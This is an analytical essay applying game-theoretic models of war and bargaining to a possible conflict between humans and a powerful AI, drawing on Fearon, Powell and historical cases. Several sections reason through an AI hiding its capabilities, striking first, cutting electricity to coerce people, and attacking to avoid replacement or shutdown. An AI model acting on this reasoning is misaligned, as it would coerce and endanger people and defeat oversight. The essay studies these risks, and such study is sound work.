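Humans could tell the AI how much a war would harm them, but it would have no reason to believe them. Whatever the truth, they would want to claim that the harm would be small so that the AI would demand less. Fearon shows that such announcements change neither the demand nor the overall risk of war. In July 1914, Russia's foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. Germany's secretary of state had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg", and the warning had little effect in Berlin.

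Mobilising an army, for example, is a more convincing signal because people afraid of war would avoid it, but it can bring on the war it was meant to prevent. Small nations have also fought wars they expected to lose in order to become known as hard to subdue, and Fearon suggests Finland and the Chechens as examples. Such a reputation would be of little use against an AI whose victory would be permanent.

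Dividing in proportion to the odds would avoid this risk, but it would give the AI only 0.6, while making a demand and risking a fight would give it 0.7 on average. Baliga and Sjöström show that when the weaker side has one of two possible costs, no other way of bargaining gives the stronger side more than a well-chosen ultimatum. So an AI that can choose how to bargain has no reason to choose the peaceful method unless it cares about what happens to humans.

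### Why the risk falls again near certain victory

The risk of war is limited because a dominant AI cannot demand more than everything. Since x can't exceed 1, y can't exceed 1 − p, and the risk of war can't exceed (1 − p)/H. With H = 0.4, this limit is 5% at p = 0.98. The formula for the risk of war does not contain p or include this limit, so used alone it would seem to imply that a dominant AI that can fight for free would go to war half the time.

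If the AI demands everything, humans fight only if their losses from fighting, h, are below 1 − p. At p = 0.98, those losses would have to be less than 2% of everything at stake, which is hard to imagine. If they were certain to exceed 2%, the risk of war would be zero.

In the table, the AI's cost of fighting falls steadily from 0.4 at even odds to zero when it is certain to win, while H stays at 0.4.

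| p | a | AI's best demand | Risk of war |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.32 | 0.64 | 10% |
| 0.7 | 0.24 | 0.78 | 20% |
| 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.92 | 30% |
| 0.86 | 0.11 | 1 | 35% |
| 0.9 | 0.08 | 1 | 25% |
| 0.98 | 0.016 | 1 | 5% |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The risk of war peaks at about 36%, just below p = 0.86, when the AI is much stronger than humans but not yet dominant. Up to that point, the AI demands more as its cost of war falls. Beyond it, the AI already demands everything, and further strength only makes humans less willing to resist. The position of the peak depends on how quickly a falls and on H.

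The risk falls in this way only if humans can survive after giving up everything. Suppose instead that they will fight any terms that leave them less than the survival floor s, and that the AI thinks s is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 5%. At p = 0.99 and a = 0.01, war is worth 0.98 to the AI. Humans accept a share z with probability z/0.05, and if they accept, the AI gets 0.02 − z more than it would from war. The AI does best by offering z = 0.01, which humans accept only 20% of the time.

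The risk of war is then 80%. In most of these wars, the floor is above 2%, so no deal would have worked. But in a quarter of them, the floor is between 1% and 2%, and the two sides could have made a deal if the AI had known the floor. As the largest share humans can keep shrinks towards zero, the risk of war rises towards 100%. A capable AI could probably avoid this mistake, though, because it can work out how much food, water and space people need without relying on what they say.

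### Is peace safer between equals?

Political scientists have long disagreed about whether peace is more likely when power is equal or unequal. The balance-of-power school holds that equals restrain each other. The preponderance school holds that a much stronger side gets what it wants without fighting, because the weaker side would be foolish to resist. Powell pointed out in *Stability and the Distribution of Power* (1996) that each school stresses one of two opposing effects. As one side grows weaker, it becomes more willing to accept any given demand, but its rival also demands more.

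In the ultimatum model, these effects cancel exactly until the AI demands everything, so p drops out of the formula. Powell reports that an earlier paper by Fearon also found that the odds of victory had no effect on the risk of war. Once the AI cannot ask for more, only the first effect remains, and war becomes less likely as the AI's advantage grows, as the preponderance school claims.

Powell modelled a different kind of bargaining, in which the two sides take turns making offers and either can attack at any time. They agree on the odds, but neither knows the other's cost of fighting, which could be anything from 0 to 1. Let q be the share the AI already holds. If p is close to q, neither side would gain by fighting. Otherwise, the side that is content with the present division makes an offer to the one that isn't. It doesn't know how much is enough, so it offers less than would guarantee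 peace and accepts some risk. If g is the gap between p and q, the risk of war is

g − g² when g is at most 0.5, and 25% when g is larger.

An AI with p = 0.6 that already holds half of everything has a gap of 0.1, so the risk is 9%. If p is 0.99 and the AI holds only 1%, the risk is 25%. With the same p, the risk drops to about 4% if the AI already holds 95%. In this model, war is least likely when each side's share matches its strength, whether or not the sides are equally strong. This could be a problem with AI, since a new system might become powerful long before it owns or controls much.

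But the 25% depends on humans believing that a war might cost the AI anything up to the value of everything at stake. If they know that it would cost the AI at most A, the ultimatum calculation applies with the roles reversed. When the gap between the AI's strength and its possessions is large, the humans' best offer then carries a war risk of (1 − h/A)/2, or zero if h is at least as large as A. If a war would cost humans 0.2 and the AI at most 0.02, holding back part of the AI's full p would risk a loss of 0.2 to save at most 0.02, so humans would do better to offer all of p and avoid any risk of war. With a dominant AI, a large gap therefore makes it likely that humans will give up a lot, but does not necessarily lead to war.

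Evidence from wars among states is inconclusive. Powell lists studies that found equal power safer, studies that found unequal power safer, and others that found no relation. One study found that the relation changed between the nineteenth and twentieth centuries. Edward Mansfield found that war was least likely at both extremes of equality and inequality, which resembles the table above. But we can learn little from these wars about an opponent that almost never loses.

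Powell thinks the results conflict partly because the studies did not account for how much each side already held. Historians have to estimate both strength and possessions, which experimenters can set in a laboratory. Hegre, in *Gravitating toward War*, adds that most studies do not properly account for size. Larger and more powerful countries have more ability and more reason to get into military conflicts, so researchers who ignore size can mistake its effect for that of inequality.

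### Why humans and AIs might misjudge each other

Goldstein argues that humans and AIs would be unusually likely to disagree about who would win, and gives seven reasons why an AI's strength is hard to judge:

- A score on an AI benchmark does not translate into a chance of winning a war.
- The fighting might be over computer networks and information, where there is little experience to go on.
- Humans and AIs have different weaknesses. Biological weapons, for example, do nothing to software.
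- No war between humans and AIs has ever taken place.
- Nobody can read an AI's plans reliably from its inner workings.
- AIs can behave unpredictably in situations unlike those they were trained on.
- AIs make decisions much faster than people.

All of these make the odds uncertain, but they don't necessarily make the two sides disagree. The AI has never fought such a war either, and may not know how it would behave in one. If both sides thought p was probably between 0.6 and 0.9, they could bargain using the average. Goldstein recognises this objection and gives three further reasons to expect disagreement. AIs and humans may interpret evidence differently, humans may be overconfident, and both sides have reason to bluff.

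In Baliga and Sjöström's model, each side knows only its own strength, p depends on both strengths, and each strength is equally likely to take any value in its range. Some way of bargaining can guarantee peace only if a + h is at least half the gap between the lowest and highest possible values of p. If p could be anywhere between 0.4 and 1, the costs must total at least 0.3. If they total only 0.21, the risk of war is at least 15% however the two sides negotiate. But if p must lie between 0.95 and 1, costs of 0.025 are enough. Peace is therefore harder to guarantee when the sides are unsure whether the AI is dominant than when they are unsure only how dominant it is.

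Dominance may also make uncertainty about the details matter less. Suppose an AI has five plans for winning, each with an independent 60% chance of working. The chance that at least one works is about 99%, so humans could be quite unsure about every plan and still conclude that they would lose. But if all five plans relied on the same software flaw, the AI's chances would be much lower.

Humans could still be overconfident. Goldstein suggests that many people will assume AIs can only ever be docile servants, and so will see their own victory as certain and bargaining as unnecessary. That assumption is harder to hold now that AI models carry out long tasks as agents, but people can accept that an AI is an agent and still believe that someone could always switch it off. Suppose the AI's true chance of winning is p = 0.99, and war would cost the AI 0.01 and humans 0.2. Anyone who puts the AI's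 chance below 78% will reject the terms it demands. If all the decision-makers think this way, there will be a war even if everyone else judges the AI's chances correctly.

To prevent such misjudgements, Goldstein recommends better tests of AI capabilities, research into how AIs work internally, and war games that involve AIs. These would help most if both sides saw the results.

### Could the AI prove its strength?

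A dominant AI could tell humans that they would lose, but a weaker AI could make the same claim. Suppose humans think an AI is equally likely to be dominant (p = 0.99) or evenly matched with them (p = 0.5). The AI knows which it is, and the costs of war are again 0.01 for the AI and 0.2 for humans.

A dominant AI can get 98% by fighting, so it won't settle for less. If humans gave 98% to every AI that claimed to be dominant, the weaker kind would claim it too, and humans would always be left with 2%. They would refuse, because they could expect 5.5% from fighting an AI of unknown strength. Humans must therefore sometimes fight an AI that claims to be dominant, or the weaker kind would have no reason to be honest.

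By Baliga and Sjöström's formula, the overall risk of war is at least 12.5% under any method of bargaining. A dominant AI must face at least a 25% risk of war to stop a weaker one from imitating it. If humans resist because they suspect a bluff, and the AI is in fact dominant, they enter a war they will almost certainly lose. If they thought the AI was more than about 57% likely to be dominant, they would do better to concede 0.98 without asking for proof, and war could be avoided.

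A demonstration could be more convincing than a claim, as long as a weaker AI could not stage the same one. But it might also reduce the AI's chances. Let p′ be the AI's chance of winning after humans have seen what it can do. If it can then dictate terms, it gets p′ + h, or everything if that is more than 1. Attacking without warning is worth p − a. A demonstration is the better choice if

p − p′ < a + h.

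Suppose a demonstration would lower the AI's chance of winning from 0.99 to 0.9. With the same costs, humans would then give up everything, so the AI would get more than the 0.98 it would expect from a surprise attack. If the demonstration would instead lower its chance to 0.6, the AI could demand only 0.8 afterwards, so it would do better to attack by surprise. An AI that couldn't dictate terms would have less to gain from a demonstration.

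A demonstration gives the advantage away only if humans can counter what it shows them. Once they know about a software flaw, hidden copies of the AI or a planned attack, they can repair the flaw, search for the copies or guard against the attack. They can do much less about a large army of robots, or about copies running in so many places that nobody could shut them all down. Japan's advantage over Russia in 1904 was the kind that can be countered once revealed. According to Fearon, the Russians would not have believed mere announcements about the quality of Japan's forces, and explaining how Japan planned to win could have ruined the plan. Baliga and Sjöström describe a similar case, in which a rebel group could prove its strength by naming its backers, but doing so would help the government cut off its funding.

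An AI whose advantage would vanish once humans learned of it may therefore prefer a surprise attack to a demonstration. But an AI that is far stronger than humans can usually reveal some of its abilities safely, because p would stay close to 1 even after humans prepared for them.

Humans may also have secrets. Suppose they have a hidden way to disable the AI, which lowers p to 0.7, while the AI still believes p is 0.99. The gap of 0.29 is larger than the combined costs of 0.21, so no deal is acceptable to both sides, and this time the AI is mistaken. Humans could correct the AI's error by revealing the method, but only if the AI couldn't then block it.

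An AI might have to use some force even to demonstrate its strength convincingly. Fearon notes that a rising state may seek a fight to show that it is stronger than others realise. An AI that would lose little by fighting a war would also lose little by a smaller attack, such as cutting off a country's electricity for a day. This could persuade humans to give in and so prevent a war, but people who depended on that electricity could die.

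## Is the dangerous time before the AI is dominant?

The bargaining model so far keeps the AI's chance of winning and the costs of war fixed, but in reality both would probably change. Goldstein gives three reasons to expect a power shift, or a change over time in the chance of winning a war: AI models improve predictably as developers add data and computing power, they sometimes gain new abilities abruptly, and they may speed up their own improvement by helping to build better AIs.

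A power shift makes promises hard to believe. Suppose that p = 0.6 and a = 0.1, so humans can keep at most 0.5, and the two sides agree that humans will keep 0.45. If p later rises to 0.9, humans can keep at most 0.2, and the AI would gain by breaking the agreement. The AI may have meant its promise, but no court or police force can enforce it. This is a commitment problem, and humans can foresee it when they make the deal.

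A fall in a, the AI's cost of fighting, also undermines the agreement. If p stays at 0.6 but a drops from 0.1 to 0.01, the largest share humans can keep drops from 0.5 to 0.41, and the AI would again gain by breaking a deal that gave them 0.45. Each further fall in a increases what the AI would gain by breaking the existing deal.

### Fighting while there is still a chance

A preventive war is an attack by the side that expects to be weaker later. Fearon worked out when such an attack is rational. Let p₁ be the AI's chance of winning now and p₂ its chance from the next period on. Both sides discount the future by a factor δ per period. If everything at stake, now and later, is worth 1, the first period is worth 1 − δ and all the later periods together are worth δ.

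If humans fight now, they can expect

(1 − p₁) − h.

If they wait, the most the AI can do for them is to leave them everything in the first period. Once it is stronger, it will demand p₂ + h, the largest share humans would give up to avoid war. Waiting is therefore worth at most

(1 − δ) + δ(1 − p₂ − h).

Humans do better to fight now if war is worth more than this, which simplifies to

δp₂ − p₁ > h(1 − δ).

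Fearon's paper has (1 − δ)² on the right because it measures the cost of war against the value of a single period. A cost of c in those units is c(1 − δ) as a fraction of everything at stake. Substituting this for h gives c(1 − δ)², so the two conditions agree.

If δ = 0.9, p₁ = 0.3, p₂ = 0.95 and h = 0.05, the left side is 0.555 and the right side is 0.005, so humans should fight. War now is worth 0.65 to them, and waiting is worth at most 0.1. If p₁ is already 0.9, the left side is −0.045 and humans no longer have this motive to fight. War is then worth only 0.05 to them, and they do better by waiting and enjoying one more good period.

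Most of the earlier examples use a higher human cost, h = 0.2. At that cost, the formula gives an AI demand of 0.95 + 0.2 = 1.15, which has to be capped at 1 because the AI can't take more than everything. Humans would get nothing after the shift, so waiting is still worth at most 0.1.

| AI's chance of winning now | Value of war now to humans | Most that waiting can be worth | Better for humans |
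|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.1 | Fight |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.1 | Fight |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 | Fight |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 | Either |
| 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.1 | Wait |

Humans therefore have the strongest reason to fight while the AI is still weak, and that reason disappears well before the AI is dominant. But they have to see the shift coming, and they have to act together because a country that shut down its own AI would still face the AIs of other countries. At p₁ = 0.1, a "war" might involve little more than switching off some data centres, and cost much less than 0.2.

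The speed of the shift matters as well as its size. With δ = 0.9, the time before the shift is worth only a tenth of everything at stake. If the shift were slow enough for this time to be worth half, waiting could be worth 0.5, and humans facing an AI with p₁ = 0.3 would no longer gain by fighting. Goldstein cites the political scientist Jack Levy, who argues that a rapid shift also leaves the declining side less time to find allies, build up its own strength or reach an accommodation.

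In this model, humans attack because they fear the peace they would have to accept once the AI is dominant, not because they fear that it will attack them later. This can happen even if they know what the AI wants and agree with it about the odds of winning a war. If they could bind themselves to fight later rather than give in, the AI would gain less from its new strength and they would have less reason to attack now. But once the AI was dominant, carrying out the threat would only hurt them, so the AI would have little reason to believe it.

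Better information may therefore fail to prevent a war, and can even bring one closer. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, gives the example of Britain before the Second World War. British leaders were at first unsure how much Hitler wanted, and made concessions hoping to satisfy him. After Germany occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia in 1939, they became more and more confident that he wanted more than they were willing to concede. Better tests of an AI's abilities could prevent a war caused by a mistake about the odds, but might also convince humans that they had to act soon.

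The historian A. J. P. Taylor claimed that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. Fearon is more cautious about the First World War. German leaders feared Russia's growing army, but they also seem to have hoped that Russia would back down over Serbia. Their fear made them more willing to risk war, but probably would not have caused one by itself.

Fearon also points out that the rising side may benefit from limiting its own growth in strength, since this can keep it from being attacked. Proposals to cap the growth of AI power rest on the same reasoning.

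### How large a shift is too large?

Fearon assumed that the rising side could dictate terms once it was stronger. Powell found a condition that works without this assumption. War breaks out, however the two sides bargain, if what the rising side can secure by fighting grows in one period by more than the two sides would save by keeping the peace. With a₁ as the AI's cost of fighting now and a₂ as its cost after the shift, the condition is

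δ(p₂ − a₂) − (p₁ − a₁) > a₁ + h.

The a₁ on each side cancels, which leaves

δ(p₂ − a₂) − p₁ > h.

A fall in the AI's cost of fighting can never satisfy this condition by itself, because the left side is at most zero if p stays the same. The AI may break its deal and demand more, but humans can still keep up to 1 − p, which is better than what they expect from a war, so they would give in again.

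A lower cost of fighting for the AI does matter when p is also rising. Suppose p will rise from 0.5 to 0.8, with δ = 0.95 and h = 0.2. War now is worth 0.3 to humans. If the AI's later cost of fighting is 0.1, it can credibly leave humans enough that waiting is worth 1 − 0.95 × 0.7 = 0.335, so peace is possible. If its later cost is zero, waiting is worth at most 1 − 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.24, which is less than 0.3, so humans fight.

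Powell gives a simpler version for very patient sides, in which war destroys a fixed fraction of everything. If war destroys a fifth, a rise in p of more than 0.25 leads to war, but if it destroys 1%, a rise of just over 0.01 is enough. The smaller threshold applies when both sides would lose little from war. If the AI would lose nothing but humans would lose 0.2, and both are very patient, p has to rise by more than 0.2 in one period.

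### Would the AI strike first?

A rising AI has a good reason to wait. In *An Economic Theory of War*, Monteiro and Debs (2018) note that the models of Fearon and Powell predict that rising states will not start wars, since peace gives them time to grow. But Monteiro and Debs count Germany and Japan in the Second World War as weak, rising states that did go to war.

One explanation, which Goldstein applies to AI, is that the rising side expects an attack and tries to strike first. Suppose an AI values winning at 1 and losing at 0, and fighting reduces either value by 0.1. It has a 40% chance of winning if it strikes now and a 20% chance if humans attack it. If nobody attacks, it will soon be dominant, which it values at 0.9. Striking is worth 0.3. Waiting is worth 0.9 if humans hold back and 0.1 if they attack, so the AI should strike only if it thinks an attack is more than 75% likely. It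 could also make an attack less likely by hiding how capable it is.

Fearon illustrates the problem of surprise attack with two gunslingers. Each would rather live in peace than risk a gunfight, but each would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other's promise to leave him alone. Repeated dealings don't help because the one who is shot can't retaliate.

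In the model, no peaceful division is safe if

AI's chance of winning if it attacks − its chance if humans attack > a + h.

An AI might win 99% of the time if it attacked first but only 70% if humans did. With a = 0.01 and h = 0.2, it insists on at least 0.98. Humans can expect 0.1 from a surprise attack, so they insist on at least that. The two demands add up to 1.08, which is more than there is to divide, so at least one side gains by attacking whatever the division. Both would still prefer many divisions to a war in which neither had the advantage of surprise, but neither can promise not to attack first.

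If the AI would win 98% of the time even if humans attacked first, humans have nothing to gain by attacking. They would accept a share of 2% or less, so peace is possible again. An AI that can win only by moving first is therefore more likely to end up in a war than an AI that would win either way.

Attacks in which the attacker loses little are less of a problem than surprise attacks that improve its odds of winning. Fearon found that if the attacker merely suffers smaller losses than the defender, the bargaining range is narrower but there is no commitment problem. He also doubts that the advantage of surprise has often been large enough to rule out peace. In July 1914, European leaders held extreme views about the value of striking first, yet they had lived in peace for years with the same weapons. A smaller advantage can still make war more likely by leaving fewer deals that both sides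 would accept.

### An edge that will not last

AI as a whole can be gaining power while a particular AI expects to lose its position, because developers keep replacing their models. A commenter on Barnett's online outline against AI takeover argued that this could make a change of power sudden. Humans now hold most of the world's wealth and political power. If they learned to align AIs reliably, AIs with other goals would have no lasting advantage over them, and powerful AIs could help humans learn this quickly. A misaligned AI that gained a large advantage might therefore suspect that it was temporary, and might have to use it fast.

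Another commenter added that an AI could be in a hurry even if humans never learned to align AI, because it might expect the next generation of AIs to have goals it disliked.

This is preventive war with the roles reversed. Suppose an AI expects humans to replace it after one period with a successor that does nothing for its goals. At δ = 0.9, even controlling everything until then would be worth only 0.1. If fighting costs it 0.01, attacking with a 15% chance of victory is worth 0.15 − 0.01 = 0.14, so it does better to attack. An AI facing replacement might therefore start a war it would probably lose. In Saklakov's shutdown model, the AI has a similar motive but is certain to win.

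The commenter gave two reasons why such a change might be violent. People would find it hard to arrange a deal that transferred a lot of power quickly, and an AI that relied on surprise could not negotiate at length beforehand.

Barnett replied that the argument treats misaligned AIs as a single group opposed to humans and aligned AIs. Barnett expected many competing groups of humans and AIs, with no clear line between aligned and misaligned. If AIs did share a grievance, humans could remove it, for example by giving them legal rights.

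The commenter doubted that governments could adapt so quickly. If AIs were allowed to own property but had no say in politics, and came to own more than 95% of all capital within a few years, governments might tax or seize it. The AIs would share an interest in preventing this, even if they shared little else. Barnett agreed that this was a real problem and a stronger argument than the others for a sudden and violent takeover. He was more hopeful, though, that existing institutions could adapt.

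If Barnett is right, an attack is less likely to succeed, since an AI acting alone would have to defeat other AIs as well as humans. This does less to remove the motive, because an AI facing replacement could still decide to act without allies. Barnett's reply also does not apply to an AI that is already dominant. If such an AI could also prevent its own replacement, its advantage would no longer be temporary and it would have no need to hurry.

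### Losing everything without a war

So far we have assumed that the AI grows stronger whatever the two sides agree. But some agreements change the balance of power, as when one country gives another a mountain pass. Fearon's *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (1996) models two states that divide territory in each period. The more territory a state holds, the better its chance of winning a war in the next period.

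Fearon proved that the weaker side won't fight at once, even though every concession invites another, if three conditions hold: the territory can be divided as finely as the two sides like, neither side prefers risk, and a small concession changes the odds of winning a war only slightly. The side making the demands takes a little at a time, and each piece is too small for the weaker side to go to war over.

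In the simplest case, the AI's chance of winning equals its share of the resources. Let x be that share and y the extra piece it demands. If humans fight now, they can expect 1 − x − h. If they yield, they have 1 − x − y for one period. After that, the AI's demands leave them with only what they could get by fighting, which has fallen to 1 − x − y − h. They yield if

(1 − δ)(1 − x − y) + δ(1 − x − y − h) ≥ 1 − x − h,

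which simplifies to

y ≤ h(1 − δ).

With δ = 0.9 and h = 0.2, the AI can take another 2% of everything in each period. If it starts with 30%, it has everything after 35 periods. Humans who would have fought over a sudden jump from p = 0.3 to p = 0.95 instead give way 35 times, because they correctly judge each time that another 2% is not worth a war.

The process can also stop by itself, depending on how strongly resources affect the odds of winning. Suppose the AI has an even chance of winning with half the resources, and each further 1% raises that chance by half a percentage point. With h = 0.2, the AI's gains stop when it holds 90% of resources. It would then win 70% of the time, so humans could expect 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1 from war, which equals the share they still hold. If h were 0.05, the AI's gains would stop at 60%.

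If each further 1% of the resources adds two percentage points to a side's chance of winning, the starting split decides the outcome. With h = 0.2, an AI that starts with more than 30% ends up with everything. One that starts with less has to make concessions to humans until it holds only 20%, which is too little for them to fight over. Since AIs own almost nothing today, this seems to favour humans, provided that both sides get equal strength from equal resources. An AI that could do more with what it had would pass the tipping point with a smaller share.

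Fearon's weaker side can eventually go "out of business" without fighting, because a state may prefer disappearing to losing a war. Humans cannot do the same if they need some minimum share to survive. If they expected the AI's demands to continue past that point, they would have a reason to fight earlier, while they still had a reasonable chance. Peace therefore depends on the AI stopping before that point, or on humans failing to foresee that it won't.

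War becomes possible again in the model when a small concession causes a jump in power. In 1939, Finland refused to give the Soviet Union tiny islands that Stalin apparently considered necessary for the defence of Leningrad. As Fearon's earlier paper explains, the Finns were reluctant largely because they expected Stalin to use the islands to press for more. The refusal led to the Winter War, which both sides had wanted to avoid.

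In Fearon's model, a jump in power of any size can start a war if the side that would gain from it is dissatisfied with its present share, makes all the demands, and faces a sufficiently patient opponent. Powell showed that the result depends on who sets the terms. If the side facing the loss of power can make take-it-or-leave-it offers, it keeps whatever the two sides save by avoiding war, which partly offsets its loss. In that case, if war destroys a fifth of everything, the jump has to be larger than 0.25 to guarantee a war.

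### Bargaining over self-improvement and off-switches

Goldstein expects two disputes between AIs and humans to be of this kind. An AI might want the right to improve itself, or want humans to give up the power to switch it off. Either concession would make the AI stronger in the next round of bargaining.

Goldstein sees no obvious compromise over self-improvement, because even a limited right to it would shift power somewhat. But in Fearon's model, the two sides can settle a limited shift like this peacefully. Humans might permit one small upgrade, see what it did, and then decide about the next. The harder problem is that humans could agree to every upgrade and still end up with almost nothing.

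Small steps in training also might not produce small steps in power. Goldstein reports that language models have suddenly become able to do tasks at which smaller models failed completely. Such a jump may not affect the odds of a war. For example, a model might start passing a programming test without becoming harder to switch off. But an upgrade that let it copy itself out of its developer's control could change the odds greatly, and humans might not know beforehand which upgrade would do this.

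Humans could give up an off-switch in parts, perhaps by agreeing not to switch off the AI in certain data centres, though it looks even harder to divide because it either works or it doesn't. Suppose the AI needs ten data centres to survive a general shutdown and rebuild. Giving up control of the first nine makes little difference, but giving up the tenth makes the AI almost impossible to stop. If both sides know this, the tenth data centre is like Finland's islands, and they could fight over it after nine peaceful concessions. If humans don't know how many the AI needs, they could give up the tenth without realising its importance.

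Humans can use the same tactics while they are the stronger side. They could add one restriction after another, each too small for the AI to start a war over, until it could no longer resist. An AI that saw this coming would be in the Finns' position, and might resist a minor restriction because of the ones that would follow.

### Could AIs keep promises that states cannot?

An AI that could bind its future self would have a strong reason to do so. In the earlier case, where p₁ = 0.3, p₂ = 0.95, δ = 0.9 and h = 0.2, war now is worth 0.5 to humans and 0.2 to the AI if the AI's present cost of fighting is 0.1. If the AI left humans everything in the first period and could guarantee them 45% of everything afterwards, waiting would be worth 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.45 = 0.505 to them. The AI would get 0.9 × 0.55 = 0.495, more than twice what it would get from war. Without a way to bind itself, the AI can't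 make this deal, only because it would gain by taking the 45% once it was dominant.

*A high-level model of AI bargaining*, a post from 2026, describes how AIs might make such commitments to each other. Before they bargain, each AI chooses a program, meaning a fixed procedure for deciding what to demand and what to do if the talks fail. One AI's program can depend on another's. For example, an AI could demand everything if it can prove that the other will give in, and otherwise accept no less than half. To make commitments believable, AIs might use fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) or tools that let others inspect how a model works. They might also leave later decisions to a successor trained to keep the agreement. States have nothing comparable, because nobody can inspect a government and confirm what it will do in ten years.

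Such commitments can also cause conflict. If one AI has bound itself to take at least 50% and the other at least 70%, they cannot agree, and each carries out whatever it had decided to do if there was no agreement. An AI might refuse to look at the other's commitments, so that the other has nothing to gain by committing first. If both do this, they may discover too late that their demands are incompatible.

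A commenter on the post suggested a milder kind of commitment, in which each side punishes excessive demands by destroying part of what the other takes. In the commenter's example, two sides that each insist on 51% would both end up with 47%, wasting 6% but avoiding an all-out fight.

The post assumes that every commitment is fully credible and that neither side has private information. Those assumptions are especially doubtful between an AI and humans. People would have to check the AI's commitment themselves, though an AI's inner workings are hard to read, or trust another AI to check it. The commitment would also have to hold later, when the AI might be able to remove it by retraining itself or build a successor without it.

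Binding commitments would not necessarily give humans better terms either. The program that demands everything from an opponent who will give in is well suited to an AI facing humans who would rather surrender than fight. If humans could not bind themselves in the same way, the AI could commit first and leave them to choose between its terms and a war they would probably lose. AIs that could make binding agreements with each other might also unite more easily, which would weaken Barnett's argument that rivalry between AIs will protect humans.

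## What has happened when force became cheap for one side?

No AI has yet been able to fight humanity at almost no cost, so most of the evidence about cheap force comes from people, states and animals. In the bargaining model, cheaper force for one side means worse terms for the other, but does not by itself make war more likely. In most of the cases below, the stronger side was far from dominant, and sometimes it was wrong to think force would be cheap.

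### Settlers and Native Americans

In 1994, the economists Terry Anderson and Fred McChesney applied this kind of reasoning to North America. Truth on the Market's *Raid or Trade?*, a summary of their article, reports that relations between settlers and Native Americans began fairly peacefully and grew worse. From the founding of the United States to about 1830, the two sides signed treaties often and fought few battles. As the frontier moved west, they increasingly settled disputes by fighting.

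Anderson and McChesney explained the change by the relative costs of raiding and trading. As The American Conservative describes their argument, a dispute was more likely to turn violent if fighting became less costly, perhaps because one side had acquired better weapons. The two sides were more likely to bargain if negotiating cost little, perhaps because other tribes recognised a tribe's right to its land.

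Their main evidence is a comparison of treaties and battles. Reason's *The War-Treaty Ratio* quotes the journalist John Tierney, who says treaties far outnumbered battles in each decade from 1790 to 1840, but battles outnumbered treaties over the next three decades. Tierney links the change to the standing army the United States set up during its war with Mexico in the 1840s. Before then, settlers who wanted land usually had to fight for it themselves or rely on local militias.

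An army can make war more attractive to settlers without making it less destructive. Suppose a piece of land is worth 100 to settlers, its owners would sell it for 30, and taking it by force costs 50. Settlers who have to pay for the fighting will buy the land. If an army does the fighting and taxpayers elsewhere cover 45 of the 50, the settlers pay only 5 and will press for war. A single dominant AI could not pass on its costs in this way, so it would have no such reason to fight. A group of AIs might, if some of them gained from a war that others paid for.

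Anderson's later book emphasises the army even more. According to a review from the Independent Institute, the book attributes the rise in wars after the American Civil War to a standing army that needed someone to fight. That is the motive of an organisation with budgets and careers to protect, and an AI has no obvious reason to share it.

The timing also doesn't fit this account neatly. The United States had a small regular army long before the 1840s, and in 1835 it began a seven-year war against the Seminoles in Florida. After 1840, gold, railways and a growing number of settlers also made western land more valuable. Many peoples of the Plains followed the bison herds, so it was harder to establish who could sell a given piece of land. Any of these factors could have led to more fighting, and a count of treaties and battles can't separate their effects.

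A treaty also does not always mean that the two sides bargained freely. In 1835, a small group of Cherokee signed away their nation's land in the Southeast without the authority of its government. The US Army then forced about 16,000 people to move west, and by a common estimate 4,000 of them died. This was closer to a capitulation, imposed on people who had mostly not agreed to it, though anyone counting treaties and battles would record it as peace.

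Prices are a better test of the model's predictions. In *The elasticity of force*, a Montana State University thesis, Wood (1992) studied the terms of treaties between Native American nations and the US government and concluded that the government used its superior military strength to pay less for land. This fits the model, in which greater strength brings better terms even if nobody fights.

The Black Hills of South Dakota show how a deal can break down. An 1868 treaty guaranteed the hills to the Lakota. After an army expedition found gold there in 1874, the government first offered to buy them, as the model predicts, but the Lakota refused. War followed in 1876, and Congress took the land the next year. The government had broken its earlier promise once the land became more valuable. The Lakota had also given up other land in earlier agreements, much like the piecemeal dispossession that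 Fearon modelled.

Barnett argues that colonisation is a poor guide to AI because it was a clash between peoples with separate legal systems, while AIs would begin inside the legal system that humans already use. Barnett adds that colonies were often unprofitable for the colonising countries.

A shared court did not protect the Cherokee, however. In 1832, the US Supreme Court ruled that Georgia's laws had no force on Cherokee land, but Georgia continued to apply them and nobody made it stop. Barnett's legal argument is more convincing for a world of many AIs that all depend on the same courts than for one dominant AI. The point about profit is also weaker than it looks, because a colony that lost money for a government could still enrich the settlers who got the land. An AI that bears the losses from its own wars should be deterred only if conquest would be unprofitable for it.

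### Do weak states give in to strong ones?

Sechser (2011), in *Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001*, collected 210 cases in which one state demanded that another change something and threatened military force if it refused. In 1962, for example, the United States demanded that the Soviet Union remove its missiles from Cuba. The target complied in full in 87 cases, or 41%.

| Position of the state making the threat | Threats | Target complied in full |
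|---|---|---|
| Higher military spending than the target | 163 | 36.2% |
| Lower military spending than the target | 47 | 59.6% |
| Nuclear weapons, against a target without them | 33 | 18.2% |
| No such nuclear advantage | 177 | 45.8% |

Stronger states therefore had less success with their threats. The comparison does not control for anything else, including how much the states demanded. The trade-off between risk and return implies that a state with little to lose by fighting can risk asking for more.

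Sechser's *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion* uses this trade-off to explain the pattern. Suppose war would cost the target either 10% or 30% of the value of what is at stake, and the state making the demand does not know which. If war would cost that state 20%, its first threat fails 8% of the time, averaged over all the odds it might assign to the target's two possible costs. If war would cost it nothing, the average rises to 22%.

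Weak states may also resist because they expect more demands later. In *Goliath's Curse* (2010), Sechser argues that a target that gives in damages its reputation. The stronger state could compensate the target by demanding less or offering something in return, but its strength makes it more likely to underestimate how much the target needs.

Suppose, for example, that the stronger state has a 60% chance of winning and war would cost the target 0.3. If there will be no further disputes, the target will give up as much as 0.9 to avoid war. Now suppose that the target expects a second dispute that counts half as much. If it gives in, the stronger state learns that war would cost the target 0.3 and will demand 0.9 again. If it fights, it can pass for a target that war would cost only 0.1, and the next demand will be 0.7. The target will therefore concede no more than 0.8 in the first dispute.

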